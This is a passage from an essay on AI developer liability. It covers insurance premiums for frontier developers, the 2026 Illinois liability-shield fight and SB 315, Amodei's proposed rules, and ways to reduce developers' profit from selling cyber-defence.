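| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own alone |

He would bar developers from using their own subsidiaries as insurers, because a company like Google or Microsoft could then insure itself without anyone outside examining its precautions. He would prefer a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. If they refused to set one up, the government could force existing insurers to form a pool. Neither arrangement obviously favours a start-up like his employer.

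Insurance premiums alone probably wouldn't slow a frontier developer down. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that they might charge 6–10% of the amount insured for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. A developer that halved its premium by being careful would save at most $100 million a year, while each month that OpenAI delayed Astra may have postponed about $860 million in sales.

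Insurers would have more influence if they could refuse cover to a developer that didn't meet their conditions. Insurers already require some companies to add a second check at login before covering them against hacking. If a developer couldn't legally operate without cover, a refusal would hurt it far more than a higher premium would. Requiring cover would also give insurers power over the whole industry, and an insurer that refused too readily could stop useful work.

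Wolff and the law professor Daniel Schwarcz have objected that insurers will find it hard to tell which developer is safer. Trout accepts this, but answers that insurers can at least charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, so that a developer pays something for the extra risk of rapid growth. A mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers. But those developers would own the insurer that judges them, and if they all underestimate a danger, their insurer may too. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial rating, to make it harder for its owners to keep premiums too low.

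The liability rule also affects how insurers behave. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its payments by preventing accidents or by helping its customers argue that they met the industry's standard. It may also prefer that standard to stay low. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about.

### The fight over liability in Illinois

Developers have lobbied over how much harm they should have to pay for. In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have covered any developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publishing requirement by agreeing to follow the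 European Union's safety rules.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the protection would have applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to property damage of more than $1 billion. It would have applied even if someone used the model to make a nuclear or biological weapon. A merely careless developer could have owed compensation for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. The bill would thus have removed this liability for the largest disasters, which are also the ones a company is least able to pay for.

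OpenAI backed the bill, and its spokesperson said in April that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter under the law on very dangerous activities, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". He has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

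In May OpenAI disowned the liability shield. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company had supported the bill for other reasons and had been "silent" on that part, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI's April statement, as reported, had praised the bill's approach without excluding the shield, so the public had good reason to think the company supported the shield. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last step the Illinois General Assembly has recorded.

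Anthropic backed a rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill also included outside audits, whistleblower protections and a way to report incidents.

Both companies then supported a third bill, SB 315, which passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that they must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and tell the state about dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Illinois is also the first state to require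 an independent audit every year.

SB 315 hardly changes what a developer pays after an accident. Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and it gives victims no new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes. The law mainly requires developers to spend some money on care (x), which becomes income for the auditors. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard. Lawmakers kept the audits but delayed the law's start from 2027 to 2028.

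Tolomia (2026) notes in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that AI companies have spent heavily to influence state and federal policy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers whose lack of reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

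In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed rules that would directly require AI developers to take precautions. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such rules could work even if no victim won a case, and they would also bind Anthropic's rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could probably afford to comply more easily than a small competitor, but the rules would also delay its own most valuable work.

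### Taking the profit out of protection

Another approach is to reduce G, the developer's gain from an incident. In the first section's example, a developer bore 60% of the harm and gained $25 million from each incident. It would buy the safety measure if it lost that gain or if its share of the harm rose above 65%. A modest increase in liability can therefore have the same effect as a ban on profiting from protection.

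The most direct way to reduce G is to make developers defend the people their models endanger, either free or at cost. OpenAI's and Anthropic's credits are a voluntary, temporary version of this. Such a requirement would also lower H, the damage from an attack, if it led hospitals and water utilities to repair their systems sooner. But protection revenue depends mostly on the danger from the whole industry, so losing it might not make one developer much more careful with its own tests.

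Free protection could also worsen the lock-in that Mint's editorial warned about, which could let the developer earn back the cost of the service later. Independent security companies would struggle to compete with a free product. A rule that developers charge only their costs would be hard to enforce, because the same chips and staff also serve other customers. Developers that couldn't profit from defence might assign their best engineers to other work.

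A levy on developers could pay for vouchers that hospitals and utilities spend with any approved supplier. This would reduce the lock-in and keep some competition. Developers would still gain, though, because some of the vouchers would be spent on their products. The government would also have to decide who is exposed enough to receive a voucher.

The Mint editorial asks whether developers should bear some liability when their agents find a software flaw and attackers exploit it before anyone can repair it. This would raise s and give developers a reason to help small organisations as well as their largest customers. But a developer could avoid the liability by not looking for flaws. Open-source projects had yet to accept repairs for about 1,400 of the possible flaws that OpenAI's programme had found. If attackers exploited 14 of these flaws and each attack did $5 million of damage, OpenAI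 would owe $70 million, even though it had offered its help for free and even if volunteers had been too busy to install the repairs.

A narrower rule could hold a developer liable only when the attackers had used its model or obtained its unpublished findings. It could also exempt a developer that promptly reported the flaw and offered a working repair. Developers could then keep searching for flaws without being responsible for every slow repair. But the victim would have to prove which model the attackers had used, and different teams can find the same flaw independently, as happened with PHP.
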